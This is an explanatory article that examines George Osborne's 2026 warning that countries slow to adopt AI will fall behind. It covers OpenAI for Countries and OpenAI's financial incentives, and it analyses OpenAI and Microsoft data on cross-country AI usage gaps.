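# George Osborne's warning that countries slow to adopt AI will fall behind

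## What did Osborne say in Delhi?

At an international summit in Delhi in February 2026, George Osborne warned that a country left behind on artificial intelligence would become weaker and poorer, and that its workers would be less willing to stay. Osborne was Britain's finance minister from 2010 to 2016. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, hired him in December 2025 to run OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships with governments. Whether he is right matters to the many governments now deciding how much to spend on AI, how soon, and with which supplier.

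India's government held the India AI Impact Summit from 16 to 20 February 2026. Digital India's *India–AI Impact Summit 2026* sums up the programme as serving the planet, people and progress. The summit was the fourth in a series, after Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, which counts 27 participating countries at the first and more than a hundred by the third. The British hosts had called theirs the AI Safety Summit. Rudra Chaudhuri of the Observer Research Foundation, who chaired a Delhi panel on adoption, recalled that Bletchley began with the hope of a global compact on risk and led to the founding of AI safety institutes. In Delhi, he said, people talked about use cases and about getting the technology to the public (Digital Watch Observatory, *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital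 Sovereignty*, 2026). *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026), an essay critical of the industry's influence, describes the same change as a dilution of the original safety vision.

Osborne was speaking to a receptive audience. The Tribune's *Enormous optimism and trust in India* (2026) reported that about 20 heads of state or government and 45 ministers attended. Chaudhuri told his panel that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had called AI adoption a huge opportunity for India and the Global South if countries went about it responsibly, and that President Macron of France had made a similar case. AI Magazine's *What's the Aim of the AI Impact Summit and Who's Attending?* listed Osborne and Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, as visitors pressing for wider adoption. Osborne also had company business in the city. OpenAI launched a national initiative,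 OpenAI for India, on 18 February, and the next day he and two colleagues met India's vice president, as LatestLY (2026) reported.

### The order of the argument

Robert Booth reported Osborne's remarks in the Guardian on 18 February. Osborne said that countries other than the United States and China both fear missing out on AI and want to protect their sovereignty. These feelings conflict, since the first is a reason to adopt foreign systems quickly and the second a reason to hold back. Osborne argued that not being left behind is "another kind of sovereignty". He said countries that fall behind would be weaker and poorer, and their workers would have less reason to stay.

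The phrase about sovereignty is Osborne's own, but the choice between American and Chinese systems is Booth's paraphrase. Osborne may have said outright that only two countries sell what the others need, or Booth may have condensed a looser remark about who builds the strongest models. Holding Osborne to the exact wording of the paraphrase would be unfair, though it fits his division of the world into two AI powers and everybody else.

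Retellings have made the warning harsher. The certification company AI CERTs, which quotes him as saying "Don't be left behind", presents the message as a matter of national survival and a stark choice between rapid adoption and possible stagnation. But a country can become weaker and poorer without its survival being at risk. "Left behind" also has no deadline attached, so it is unclear whether a government that waits two years to see which tools work has fallen behind or has saved some money.

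Osborne's argument gets most of its persuasive force from the step about sovereignty. A minister who worries about sovereignty in the usual sense wants to know who controls the AI that the country's hospitals and tax offices rely on, and whether a foreign company could raise the price, withdraw the model, or switch off the service on its government's orders. Osborne's other kind of sovereignty is what a country is able to do and afford. He has a point, because a state with complete legal control over a failing economy has few real options. But a country can gain his kind of sovereignty while losing the usual kind, for instance by running its public services very well on a system it cannot replace. The minister's worry then remains, and Osborne has shown at most that it has to be weighed against his kind of sovereignty.

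Others stretched the word too. Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026), an account of the week by the maker of the Firefox browser, opens by observing that no one could agree what "sovereignty" means. Researchers from Brookings, an American think tank, heard several panels approach AI sovereignty from different standpoints. They found that many panellists accepted that most countries lack the scale to develop large general-purpose models and preferred to aim at particular national needs, such as AI that works in more languages. When OpenAI (2026) announced its Indian initiative, it promised to build "sovereign AI capabilities" with the Tata Group, an Indian conglomerate, a usage in which a country's AI can count as sovereign even though an American company helps to supply it.

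### Four claims inside one warning

Taken apart, the warning contains four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

1. A country that is slow to adopt AI becomes poorer.
2. It becomes weaker.
3. Its workers leave.
4. The realistic suppliers of AI are American or Chinese.

"Poorer" can mean poorer than today, poorer than other countries, or poorer than the same country would have been had it moved sooner. Suppose two countries start with equal incomes, and one grows by 2 per cent a year with the help of AI while the other grows by 1.5 per cent. After twenty years the slower country is about 35 per cent richer than when it started, but about 9 per cent poorer than its neighbour. Anyone who took "poorer" to mean falling living standards would be wrong about that country, though Osborne could fairly say that it fell behind. The third comparison is the useful one for a finance minister,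 because it is the only one that can be weighed against the cost of adopting early.

The meaning of "weaker" is less clear. It could mean that a poorer country has less money for its army and diplomats, which already follows from the claim about income. It could also mean something separate, such as armed forces that lack tools their rivals have, or less bargaining power in trade talks. Dependence is another form of weakness, and adopting AI quickly may increase it, since a government that does so by tying itself to one foreign supplier gives that supplier some leverage.

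The claim about workers is similar. People move to richer countries for higher pay, so if late adoption lowers pay, some will emigrate, as they would if anything else lowered it. A more interesting possibility is that skilled people would leave a country where the pay is just as good because employers there do not let them use the best tools. Osborne's wording was also milder than the version in the list. He spoke of willingness to stay, and many people who would like to leave a country never do, because they cannot get a visa or because of family.

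Osborne's argument gives governments a reason to approach OpenAI only if they also accept his claim about suppliers. A government could accept everything he said about falling behind and then buy from a European company, or run an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are published, so anyone with suitable computers can use it) in its own data centre. The two-way choice was also lopsided in Delhi, where governments could meet the heads of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic but had much less chance to hear a Chinese offer. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* quotes one participant who called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent", because the dates overlapped with the Chinese New Year.

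### Three meanings of "adopt"

All four claims depend on what counts as adopting AI. It could mean at least that a country's people use AI, that its organisations build AI into their work, or that its state signs a deal with a supplier. OpenAI's announcement for India touched on nearly all of these. The company cited more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users there, promised to speed up "enterprise adoption" (use by firms), and described new infrastructure to be built with a large partner, though the first partner it named was a company, not the Indian state.

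If Osborne meant use by people, governments have a fairly small role in adoption. India reached its 100 million weekly users before OpenAI for India existed, and a state can mostly just avoid obstructing adoption or help with internet access, prices, schooling and languages. Trust may matter as well. Sunak said in Delhi that Western publics feel mainly anxiety about AI while Indians feel optimism, and he called closing that gap "as much a policy task as it is a technical one". The claim about workers looks weakest on this reading, because a translator or programmer who can open ChatGPT at home does not have to emigrate to get it. The claim about income is uncertain too, because a count of users is weak evidence of how much people do with the tools or how demanding the work is.

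The warning is most plausible when adoption means use by organisations. If AI raises a country's income, it will do so largely because firms, hospitals and public offices produce more or better work with it, and workers may well prefer employers who have managed this. But this kind of adoption is slow and expensive. Terah Lyons, who heads AI and data policy at the bank JPMorgan Chase, told Chaudhuri's panel that the hardest questions in the field are now human and institutional rather than technical, and that the real difficulty is making AI useful to organisations. The bank spends close to $20 billion a year on technology and has used some form of AI for more than ten years. Few firms in poorer countries can do the same just by deciding to, and a government cannot bring it about by decree.

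Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's minister for information technology, gave the panel examples of how governments use AI, including tools that help teachers plan lessons and assess pupils, and tools that help community health workers make diagnoses. She said her ministry starts from a problem and asks whether AI is the best way to solve it. A country that works this way may decide against AI for some purposes without being behind in any way that should worry it.

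The remaining kind of adoption is a deal between a state and a supplier, which is what Osborne's job is about. When OpenAI appointed him, its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that governments need help understanding how AI fits into their economic strategy and public services, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025). If adoption means signing such a deal, the warning that countries without one will fall behind is much harder to believe, because a contract does not itself make anybody more productive. It may lead to cheaper access, training or data centres that firms and schools then use, or to little more than an announcement. Citizens and companies can also use AI heavily in a country whose government has signed no deal.

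The terms of a deal also decide whether it strengthens the state that signs it, so two governments could sign with the same company and end up with very different amounts of control. Ingabire said Rwanda refuses deals in which a foreign company trains its product on Rwandan data and leaves the country with only an application. She wants suppliers to train Rwandans and develop the systems with them, so that the skills stay in the country.

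Osborne's warning draws on all three meanings of adoption. The economic case for it rests mostly on use by organisations, the figures companies like to quote are mostly about use by people, and the decision a minister can make on the spot is to sign a deal. Evidence for one kind of adoption does not automatically support another. For example, a study showing that lawyers or programmers work faster with AI is not by itself evidence for a national partnership with OpenAI.

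### How the message changed during 2026

Osborne had been in the post for less than two months when he spoke in Delhi, since eWeek's *Ex-UK Chancellor Osborne Joins OpenAI* gives January as his starting date. In June he repeated the warning to the broadcaster CNBC at SXSW London, a technology and culture festival. The organisers described his session there, on 4 June, much more optimistically. SXSW London's *From Policy to Practice* says it would address how to build the foundations that let people, businesses and public services use AI well, including infrastructure, regulation, workforce readiness, public adoption and localised tools. That agenda is wider than keeping up with other countries, and a government would have to do most of the work at home whichever supplier it chose. London Tech Week's *George Osborne* lists him four days later in a session on the case for developing sovereign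 AI in Europe, a subject he had tried to redefine in Delhi.

By December he was addressing the worry about control more directly. *Gitex 2026* (Cabral, 2026) reports that he told a technology fair in Dubai that governments, not OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, are in charge of AI ambitions. He also called the United Arab Emirates a major player in world AI, which Al Bayan used as its headline in *الإمارات لاعب رئيسي في المشهد العالمي للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The Emirates are a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's project to build very large data centres, so he was praising a customer of OpenAI. Even so, the remark complicates the picture from February, because it presents a country other than the United States or China as a leader in its own right.

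The remark about governments being in charge is true in that a state decides what it wants from AI and whether to sign. When the ministers in Delhi talked about sovereignty, they were asking whether a state stays in charge once its schools and ministries depend on a system that someone else owns. AI and the systems around it can also weaken a country after it has adopted them. At the same fair in Dubai, the Emirati technology group G42 warned of more cyber security incidents in the coming year.

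## What does OpenAI for Countries offer, and what does OpenAI gain?

The ministers Osborne warned in Delhi could respond by signing with OpenAI for Countries, the programme he runs. OpenAI launched it on 7 May 2025 as part of Stargate, the data-centre project it had announced with President Trump that January (OpenAI, 2025). Stargate is a joint venture with the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX. It aims to invest up to $500 billion in the United States by 2029, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the idea for the programme came after the Paris summit in February 2025, where several countries had shown interest in their own Stargate projects.

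OpenAI offered to help build data centres inside the partner country and to provide citizens with a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture. It would also keep improving the security of its models and raise a national start-up fund with local money and its own. Partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate. The company wanted ten such projects with countries or regions in the first phase.

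Participating countries would also help to fund the infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI*, but OpenAI did not say how much they would pay or how the costs would be split. On these terms, OpenAI could ask a government to fund three things: a data centre in its own country, the start-up fund and Stargate. Ten days after the launch, in a note on security, OpenAI described the Stargate money as investment "here in the U.S." A stake in Stargate may earn a return, but it adds no computing power in the partner country, so a finance minister would have to defend it purely as an investment.

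OpenAI said it would also work with the American government, which controls exports of advanced technology, to decide where the company's systems can go. Its security note lists three guiding principles: to keep the company's technological lead, to build an international coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI", and to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. By democratic AI the company means, among other things, that people can choose how they use AI and that governments do not use it to amass control. Axios noted that there is plenty of disagreement about the term. Lehane told Axios that the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI. Nine months before Osborne spoke in Delhi, company policy was therefore already close to the choice between American and Chinese systems that Booth attributed to him, which makes Booth's paraphrase easier to believe.

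Hosting a data centre does not give a country control of the models inside it. Under the security note, OpenAI must directly approve any access to its models or internal systems. The company also assesses the risks of each new model before deploying it, and warns that some advanced models may be unsuitable for certain locations. This caution is reasonable, because a stolen frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) could do harm anywhere. But it means a country could help pay for a data centre and still have to wait for the newest model.

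### The menu of January 2026

By January 2026 Osborne was in charge, and the new offers had more to do with using AI than with building data centres. He set them out on 21 January, four weeks before Delhi, in OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026). He also gave an earlier version of his warning there, writing that a few countries will pull further ahead while others risk falling behind "in ways that will be difficult to reverse". That is a stronger claim than the one Booth reported. If a lag is hard to reverse, a government that waits two years to see which tools work may lose more than two years of benefits.

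The essay introduced a longer OpenAI report, *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026). "Capability overhang" is the company's name for the gap between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them. OpenAI proposed to close the gap with six offers.

| Area | What OpenAI offered | Partners or places named |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Access to AI tools at scale, training for teachers and students, research on how AI affects learning | Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the United Arab Emirates, Italy's association of university rectors |
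| Health | Work with ministries and health systems on information for patients and on care | None |
| Skills | Courses and certificates that employers recognise | Canada, Australia, the Emirates, and unnamed markets in Europe, the Middle East and Africa |
| Cybersecurity | Help against scams, fraud and cybercrime | None |
| Disasters | Help with preparing for, responding to and recovering from natural disasters | K-water, South Korea's water authority (still under discussion) |
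| Start-ups | National accelerators and a programme for students | None |

Most of these cost less than a data centre and can start sooner. They also suit a government that has no spare electricity or does not want to invest in Stargate. Some were still plans, and only education had a list of first partners.

OpenAI said the initiative would expand the reach of its products, and it hoped to encourage deeper use of them, RTÉ reported. Osborne and Lehane pitched the project to government officials. Osborne's essay was therefore both a warning and a sales document. A health ministry that accepts his warning could still train its nurses on another company's model, or decide that it needs better patient records first.

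### From talks to contracts

When OpenAI hired Osborne in December 2025, the programme had engaged with more than 50 countries, according to GMX's *Ex-chancellor George Osbourne joins OpenAI*. A month later the company counted 11 countries with established partnerships. Some of those partnerships are with firms, so the count does not reliably show how many governments have committed themselves. For example, OpenAI's named partner for a computing campus in Sydney is the data-centre company NEXTDC.

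One early agreement is the memorandum of understanding that Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, signed with OpenAI on 17 November 2026 at a conference in California. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*, describes it as a non-binding pact. The two sides will explore the use of AI in the science ministry's paperwork and the training of civil servants, and start-ups could get mentoring and technical help. A joint team will agree on goals and draft an initial work plan, and the parties will decide later what each provides. OpenAI wrote that the memorandum "sets no investment or purchasing commitment".

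The memorandum does not legally commit Chile to buy anything or OpenAI to invest anything. But a minister who has announced a partnership has a political reason to make it work, and the joint team gives OpenAI regular access to officials before any competition for a contract begins. *OpenAI en Chile* (2026), a column in the Chilean outlet El Mostrador, argues that the main risk is that the state, in its hurry to modernise, will give a corporation disproportionate influence over capacities and priorities that public decisions should shape, rather than the use of OpenAI's tools itself. This objection applies directly to Osborne's warning, which is an argument for hurrying.

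The US Commerce Department also supports OpenAI's Chilean partnership through a programme that promotes American AI exports. OpenAI is one of the programme's anchor partners.

Contracts create obligations and set prices, quantities and terms for leaving. Constantin contrasts Chile with Abu Dhabi, which in the same month signed four deals with OpenAI covering permits and investments. Large projects can stall even after a public launch. OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its British data-centre project, in April 2026 and said it would go ahead when regulation and energy costs allowed.

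A government that takes the warning seriously can sign a memorandum quickly at little cost, though the memorandum by itself changes little. Rushing a contract can be expensive, because a ministry needs time before signing to compare suppliers and secure the right to move its data and staff to another system.

### What OpenAI gains

When OpenAI for Countries launched, Axios wrote that global expansion would be one key to making OpenAI's huge investments pay off. The company has since become more explicit about money. In a memo to staff on 3 December 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said revenue would be the company's "north star", with earlier revenue counting for more than later revenue. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, relays the memo from Bloomberg. Brockman called OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users a proxy that needs "a second step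 to turn into revenue". He also asked staff to plan around six months, not two years.

On the same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, nearly 20 per cent below target, which implies a target of a little over $60 billion. OpenAI also expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year.

By Brockman's standard, a memorandum like Chile's is worth little until a ministry buys something. National partnerships take years to show results, so a six-month horizon probably adds to the pressure on Osborne's team to turn memoranda into contracts. Governments may also lead OpenAI to other customers. Most of OpenAI's revenue now comes from businesses, Brockman said in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026). Pupils and civil servants who learn on ChatGPT may later ask for it at work.

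Deeper use does not automatically bring in more money. Subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus plan pay $20 a month however much they use it, but heavy users cost OpenAI more to serve. The company gains if those users keep paying, move to a more expensive plan or persuade an employer to buy. OpenAI therefore benefits from ending the capability overhang, but less directly than from a signed contract.

Partner countries can also supply computing power and capital. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it aimed to spend about $600 billion in total on computing by 2030, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. A government that pays for part of a data centre reduces what OpenAI has to spend. The Emirates, for example, are a partner in both Stargate and the education programme. In October, Emirati investors were leading OpenAI's new funding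 round together with Coatue, an American investment firm. One person familiar with the talks told CNBC that OpenAI was also negotiating for more computing capacity from the Emirates. The Emirates, which Osborne praised in Dubai six weeks later, are therefore both a customer of OpenAI and a likely source of its capital.

The funding round is meant to carry OpenAI to a stock-market listing. The company confidentially filed preliminary papers with the American regulator in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that going public then would be "ill-advised". The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In September it wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or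 more, but investors showed less interest than it expected. It is now seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A long list of partner countries could help persuade investors, even if many of the agreements are not binding.

### Osborne's appointment

OpenAI announced Osborne's hire on 16 December 2025. He runs the programme from London as managing director, and gave up his job at the investment bank Evercore. When he was appointed, he was also chair of the British Museum, president of the Northern Powerhouse Partnership, which campaigns for the economy of northern England, and co-host of the podcast Political Currency, as eWeek noted. Since leaving front-line politics he had also edited London's Evening Standard, advised the asset manager BlackRock and taken an advisory role with the cryptocurrency company Coinbase.

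As a former finance minister, Osborne knows people few salespeople know, which helps to explain why an AI company would want him. In 2012 he hired Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, to run the Bank of England. In September 2026 he went to Carney's investment summit in Toronto and said OpenAI was exploring data-centre deals in Canada because of the country's land and energy. He also called Carney's plan "very impressive", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's head of countries says Canada has the energy and land*. Canada does have both, and none of this is improper.

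Britain's Business Appointment Rules require former ministers to seek advice before taking a new job, but only for two years after they leave office. Osborne left the Treasury in July 2016, so the requirement lapsed in July 2018, more than seven years before he joined OpenAI.

The journalist Chris Stokel-Walker nevertheless wrote in The Guardian's *George Osborne has a new job in tech* (2025) that the appointment was "an alarming augur of what is to come". He argued that the biggest AI firms are starting to behave "less like normal companies and ..." by negotiating national partnerships, and that hiring a politician of Osborne's rank is another sign of this.

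In explaining the hire, Lehane came close to accepting the description but rejected the alarm. He said that he and Osborne both believed that AI is becoming critical infrastructure, and that early decisions about how people build, govern and deploy it will shape economics and geopolitics for years. He added that OpenAI's work with governments aimed to ensure that AI systems rest on democratic values (Business Chief's *How Will George Osborne Push Global Expansion at OpenAI?*). Osborne said that OpenAI's leaders care deeply about developing AI responsibly. He has come closest to answering the accusation itself in a remark that Cabral reported from Dubai a year later, that governments, not Altman, are in charge of AI ambitions.

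Both sides are partly right. Oil companies and arms makers have negotiated with states for generations without becoming governments, and OpenAI cannot tax anyone or pass a law. It has the Commerce Department's support, and Washington has a say over exports, so it looks more like a national champion selling abroad. Stokel-Walker's description fits better where OpenAI decides which of its models may run in which country, because that choice could affect what a partner state can do. Osborne did not address such decisions in his remark in Dubai.

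### Sunak and Clifford

Osborne is one of several British political figures who have joined technology companies. The Spectator Australia traces the trend to Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister, who joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2018. It attributes the trend more to a change in how large technology companies approach politics than to any change in Britain.

Rishi Sunak now advises Microsoft and Anthropic, OpenAI's most direct competitor. He took these roles in October 2025, about fifteen months after leaving Downing Street, so the two-year rule did apply to him. When he called in Delhi for people and firms to adopt AI more widely, he too had ties to companies that would benefit.

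Matt Clifford, the public face of Britain's strategy for sovereign AI, joined Anthropic in September 2026 as managing director of international affairs. He also chaired ARIA, a British agency with £800 million of public money for high-risk research, and at first he planned to stay on and stand aside only from matters involving Anthropic. Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, objected that an Anthropic executive would see confidential information about British companies that his employer might want to buy. Anthropic had bought at least four start-ups that year. Clifford then announced that he would step down so that the new job would not become "a distraction", though he would remain as interim chair for six months. He insisted that nobody had asked him to resign. He said he chose Anthropic because it takes seriously people's wish for a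 real say in how AI is used.

Clifford's move is much harder to defend than Osborne's as a matter of public duty. He went straight from shaping British AI policy to a company with a large stake in it, and for a time he planned to hold a public post alongside the private one. Osborne had been out of government for nine years and had no AI policy to sell. But his job leaves the credibility of his advice more open to question than Clifford's, because what he advises governments to do is so close to what he is paid to offer them.

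### How much his word is worth

Osborne's job is to encourage governments to adopt AI, so he would very probably have warned the Delhi audience against falling behind whether or not the warning was true. Some invented figures show how little his warning should therefore change a listener's mind. If a listener thinks the warning is equally likely to be true or false, and believes Osborne would give it 95 per cent of the time if it were true and 90 per cent if it were false, hearing him should raise the listener's confidence from 50 per cent to about 51. If the listener instead heard it from an economist with nothing to sell, who would give it 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent if it were false, the listener's confidence should rise to 80 per cent.

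Osborne's salary is a reason to discount his warning, but it is not evidence that late adopters will prosper, so confidence in the warning should fall no lower than it was before he spoke. He may also have believed the warning before he took the job. He said on joining that he had asked himself which company was the most exciting and promising in the world, and had concluded that it was OpenAI. Researchers with no stake in OpenAI can test what he told ministers about income and emigration.

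OpenAI's usage figures are stronger evidence than its word alone, but they are not independent. The company can see how people in more than 70 countries use ChatGPT, which outsiders cannot, but it chooses what to measure and publish. Its statements are most credible when they go against its interest. OpenAI had good reason to make the Chilean agreement sound large, so its statement that the memorandum commits nobody to invest or buy is easy to believe.

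## How large is the gap in AI use between countries, and is it growing?

People in rich countries use AI considerably more than people in poor ones, but it is much less clear whether the gap is growing. The main figures come from three companies that sell AI. OpenAI counts how much work its models do for each subscriber, and Microsoft estimates how many people use AI at all. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age people. A country can rank high on one of these measures and low on another.

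### How hard ChatGPT works for its subscribers

OpenAI's report on the capability overhang, released with Osborne's essay in January 2026, is about intensity of use, meaning how much people use a tool they already have and how demanding the work is. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and OpenAI counts the units of text in those steps, called reasoning tokens. Harder questions usually take more of them.

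OpenAI counted only people who pay for ChatGPT Plus, since they all get the same models and tools. It compared the median subscriber with a "power user" at the 95th percentile. The power user used seven times as many reasoning tokens in total and almost three times as many per message, so power users seem to ask harder questions and more of them. The average OpenAI employee used fifteen times as many reasoning tokens as the typical subscriber.

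Many ordinary activities show differences like the sevenfold one that OpenAI treats as a sign of unused potential. The keenest members of a public library probably borrow several times as many books as the typical member, but that doesn't mean the typical member is falling behind. Someone who pays for ChatGPT to help with letters may not need it for anything harder. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* raises the same doubt about another of the report's figures, that 19 per cent of active users on ChatGPT's plan for large organisations have never used its data analysis tool. Some of them may have no data to analyse.

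OpenAI compared the more than 70 countries where ChatGPT has the most users and found that subscribers in the leading countries used three times as many reasoning tokens as subscribers in the lagging ones. The gap varied by task. People in Singapore, the heaviest users for programming, sent more than three times as many messages about code as people in a typical country. For looking up information and making images, the leading countries were only 46 per cent ahead. The gaps were also large for tools that carry out work in several steps, such as the coding agent Codex, but small for voice and search.

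Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest token counts, and all three are much poorer than Singapore or the Netherlands. Osborne found results like this encouraging. He wrote in his essay for OpenAI that the gap between countries "isn't driven by income alone" and that some countries were already using AI to solve harder problems, whatever their resources.

Another explanation is who can afford Plus, which costs $20 a month, or $240 a year. That is 0.4 per cent of an average income of $60,000, and plenty of people will pay that much out of curiosity. In a country where the average income is $1,500, it is 16 per cent, and hardly anyone will pay unless the subscription earns the money back. Subscribers there are likely to be programmers, freelancers and others whose work depends on the tool. OpenAI concedes in a note on its method that Plus users in lower-income markets "may be more intensive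 users than the average resident".

Ranking countries by use per subscriber can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose two countries have 1,000 inhabitants each. In the richer one, 100 people subscribe. Twenty are heavy users who each consume 30 units a month, and 80 are light users who each consume 5. Together they consume 1,000 units, an average of 10 per subscriber. In the poorer country only five people subscribe, but all are heavy users, so they consume 150 units, an average of 30. Use per subscriber is therefore three times as high in the poorer country, the same ratio that OpenAI found between its leading and lagging countries. Yet the richer country uses almost seven times as much per inhabitant.

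Osborne wrote that some countries use three times more thinking capabilities "per person" than others. A minister would naturally take that to mean per inhabitant, but the chart behind the claim shows use per active Plus subscriber. It leaves out everyone on the free version, which in a poor country is probably nearly everyone who uses ChatGPT. OpenAI points out that the chart also leaves out the most advanced users, who pay for a more expensive plan or connect to the models directly, and so it considers its estimate of the overhang conservative. That may be true of the gap between typical and expert users, but it doesn't make the comparison between countries more reliable.

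The result from Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam is still useful to ministers, because it shows that skilled people there can get the same tools as people in California and that those who pay for them use them heavily. The ranking is also an awkward basis for a warning about poverty, because many wealthy countries rank below Pakistan, and few people would expect Pakistan to overtake them in income as a result.

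heise online's main objection is that OpenAI treats more reasoning tokens as more productive work. Nothing in the count shows that the answer was any use, or that the person who asked did anything with it. Osborne wrote that the differences between countries "already translate into real productivity gains", but the nearest support in OpenAI's report is a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 organisations, in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time. People with more complicated jobs may both use more features and have more time to save. heise online also notes that OpenAI cannot see how much a country uses other companies' models. Someone in Nairobi who uses DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that has spread in parts of Africa, is invisible in these figures.

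The January report also gives no earlier figure for the gap between countries, so although it says the overhang may widen, it cannot show whether it already has.

### A widening gap between firms

OpenAI does have figures over time for firms. *The Participation Economy* (2026), its paper for ministers of the G20 group of large economies, compares the tenth of business customers that use AI most with the tenth in the middle. The top tenth produced 2.6 times as many output tokens per active user as the middle tenth in January 2026, and 8.3 times as many in June.

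Part of the reason is probably the spread of AI agents, which can work for hours on a single request. OpenAI took a small random sample of people who use Codex on individual accounts and had a model estimate how long a person would need to do the work they requested. In December 2025, almost none had made a request estimated to take a person more than eight hours. By May 2026, more than a quarter had. An employee who hands such jobs to several agents at once will use far more tokens than a colleague who asks a chatbot to improve an email.

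Both groups of firms already had access to the models, so OpenAI thinks access alone does not explain the gap. It points instead to training, changes in how firms organise work, and the information and tools they connect to the models. Its usage figures fit this explanation. At the firms that use AI most, 19 per cent of weekly users used "skills", one of the product's more advanced features, against 3 per cent at typical firms. Terah Lyons of JPMorgan Chase similarly told the panel in Delhi that the difficulty was human and institutional. OpenAI's explanation suggests that most of the gap could remain even if a government bought subscriptions for every firm in the country.

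The comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI reselects the top tenth of firms each month by how much AI they use, so the group will always look extreme, and a few firms running very large teams of agents could raise its figure substantially. The paper also acknowledges that tokens "are not the economic outcome", and heise online had made a similar objection in January. An agent that fails and retries ten times uses more tokens than one that succeeds at once.

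Even so, this is the strongest sign in OpenAI's data that some firms are pulling ahead. If the firms that use AI most are concentrated in a few countries, those countries could pull ahead too, without any change in the number of people who use AI. But the ratio that tripled compares firms regardless of country, and the January figures count reasoning tokens among individual subscribers, so the two cannot be combined to show a trend between countries.

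### How many people use AI at all

Microsoft's figures come closer to what most people mean by adoption. The company estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, from any company, during a given period. It starts with anonymised data about activity on its own platforms, adjusts for differences between countries in operating systems, devices and internet access, and scales the result up to the working-age population.

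The gap in AI use between the Global North and the Global South grew from 10.6 percentage points in the second half of 2025 to 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026, by Microsoft's estimates. In the second half of 2025, 24.7 per cent of working-age people in the North used AI, against 14.1 per cent in the South (Microsoft, 2026). *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (Microsoft, 2026) put the shares at 27.5 and 15.4 per cent for the first quarter of 2026. The newest edition, published on 21 September, covers 147 economies (MediaPost, *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls*, 2026). It puts the shares at 28.8 and 16.2 per cent for the second quarter, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

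| Period | North | South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between the North and the South as widening, and it did grow from 10.6 to 12.1 percentage points between late 2025 and early 2026. The ratio between the two rates hardly changed, rising from 1.75 to 1.79 and then slipping to 1.78 in the newest quarter. The share of people who use AI is still a little under twice as high in the North as in the South, as it was in early 2025.

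The two descriptions differ because the North started higher. If use had grown by 10 per cent in both groups after late 2025, it would have reached 27.2 per cent in the North and 15.5 per cent in the South, and the gap would have widened to 11.7 points. Most of the widening that Microsoft observed came from this difference in starting points. The company also wrote that adoption in the North grew "nearly twice as fast" during 2025, which is correct in percentage points (1.8 against 1.0). Relative to where each group started, adoption grew by 7.9 per cent in the North and 7.6 per cent in the South.

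Both ways of counting are valid. The gap in percentage points measures how many more people out of every hundred use AI elsewhere, and that is the number that matters to a minister if each of those people produces more because of it. But this gap is zero before anyone uses a technology and close to zero once everyone does, so it has to widen at first whenever some countries start sooner. With 18.8 per cent of the world's working-age people using AI, one would expect the gap to be widening now whether or not the South eventually catches up completely.

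Measuring the gap in time is perhaps more useful for judging who is behind. The South gained 0.8 percentage points in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would need almost four years to reach the North's current share, and the North's share will presumably have risen by then. Four years is a real delay, but the estimate is crude, and a small change in the quarterly gain would alter it considerably. The figures for late 2025 and early 2026 are also not quite comparable, because Microsoft switched from half-year to quarterly periods, and fewer people will use a product at least once in three months than in six.

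AI use also varies widely between individual countries, which the averages don't show. The United States, whose companies build most of the leading models, ranked only 21st in the first quarter of 2026, up from 24th, with 31.3 per cent of working-age people using AI. In the second quarter it reached 33.0 per cent and stayed 21st, according to a Chinese report of the new edition, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Spain was sixth with 45.1 per cent, while Japan, which Microsoft counts in the North, had 24.7 per cent. That gap of about 20 points is much larger than the 12.6 points between the average Northern and Southern shares.

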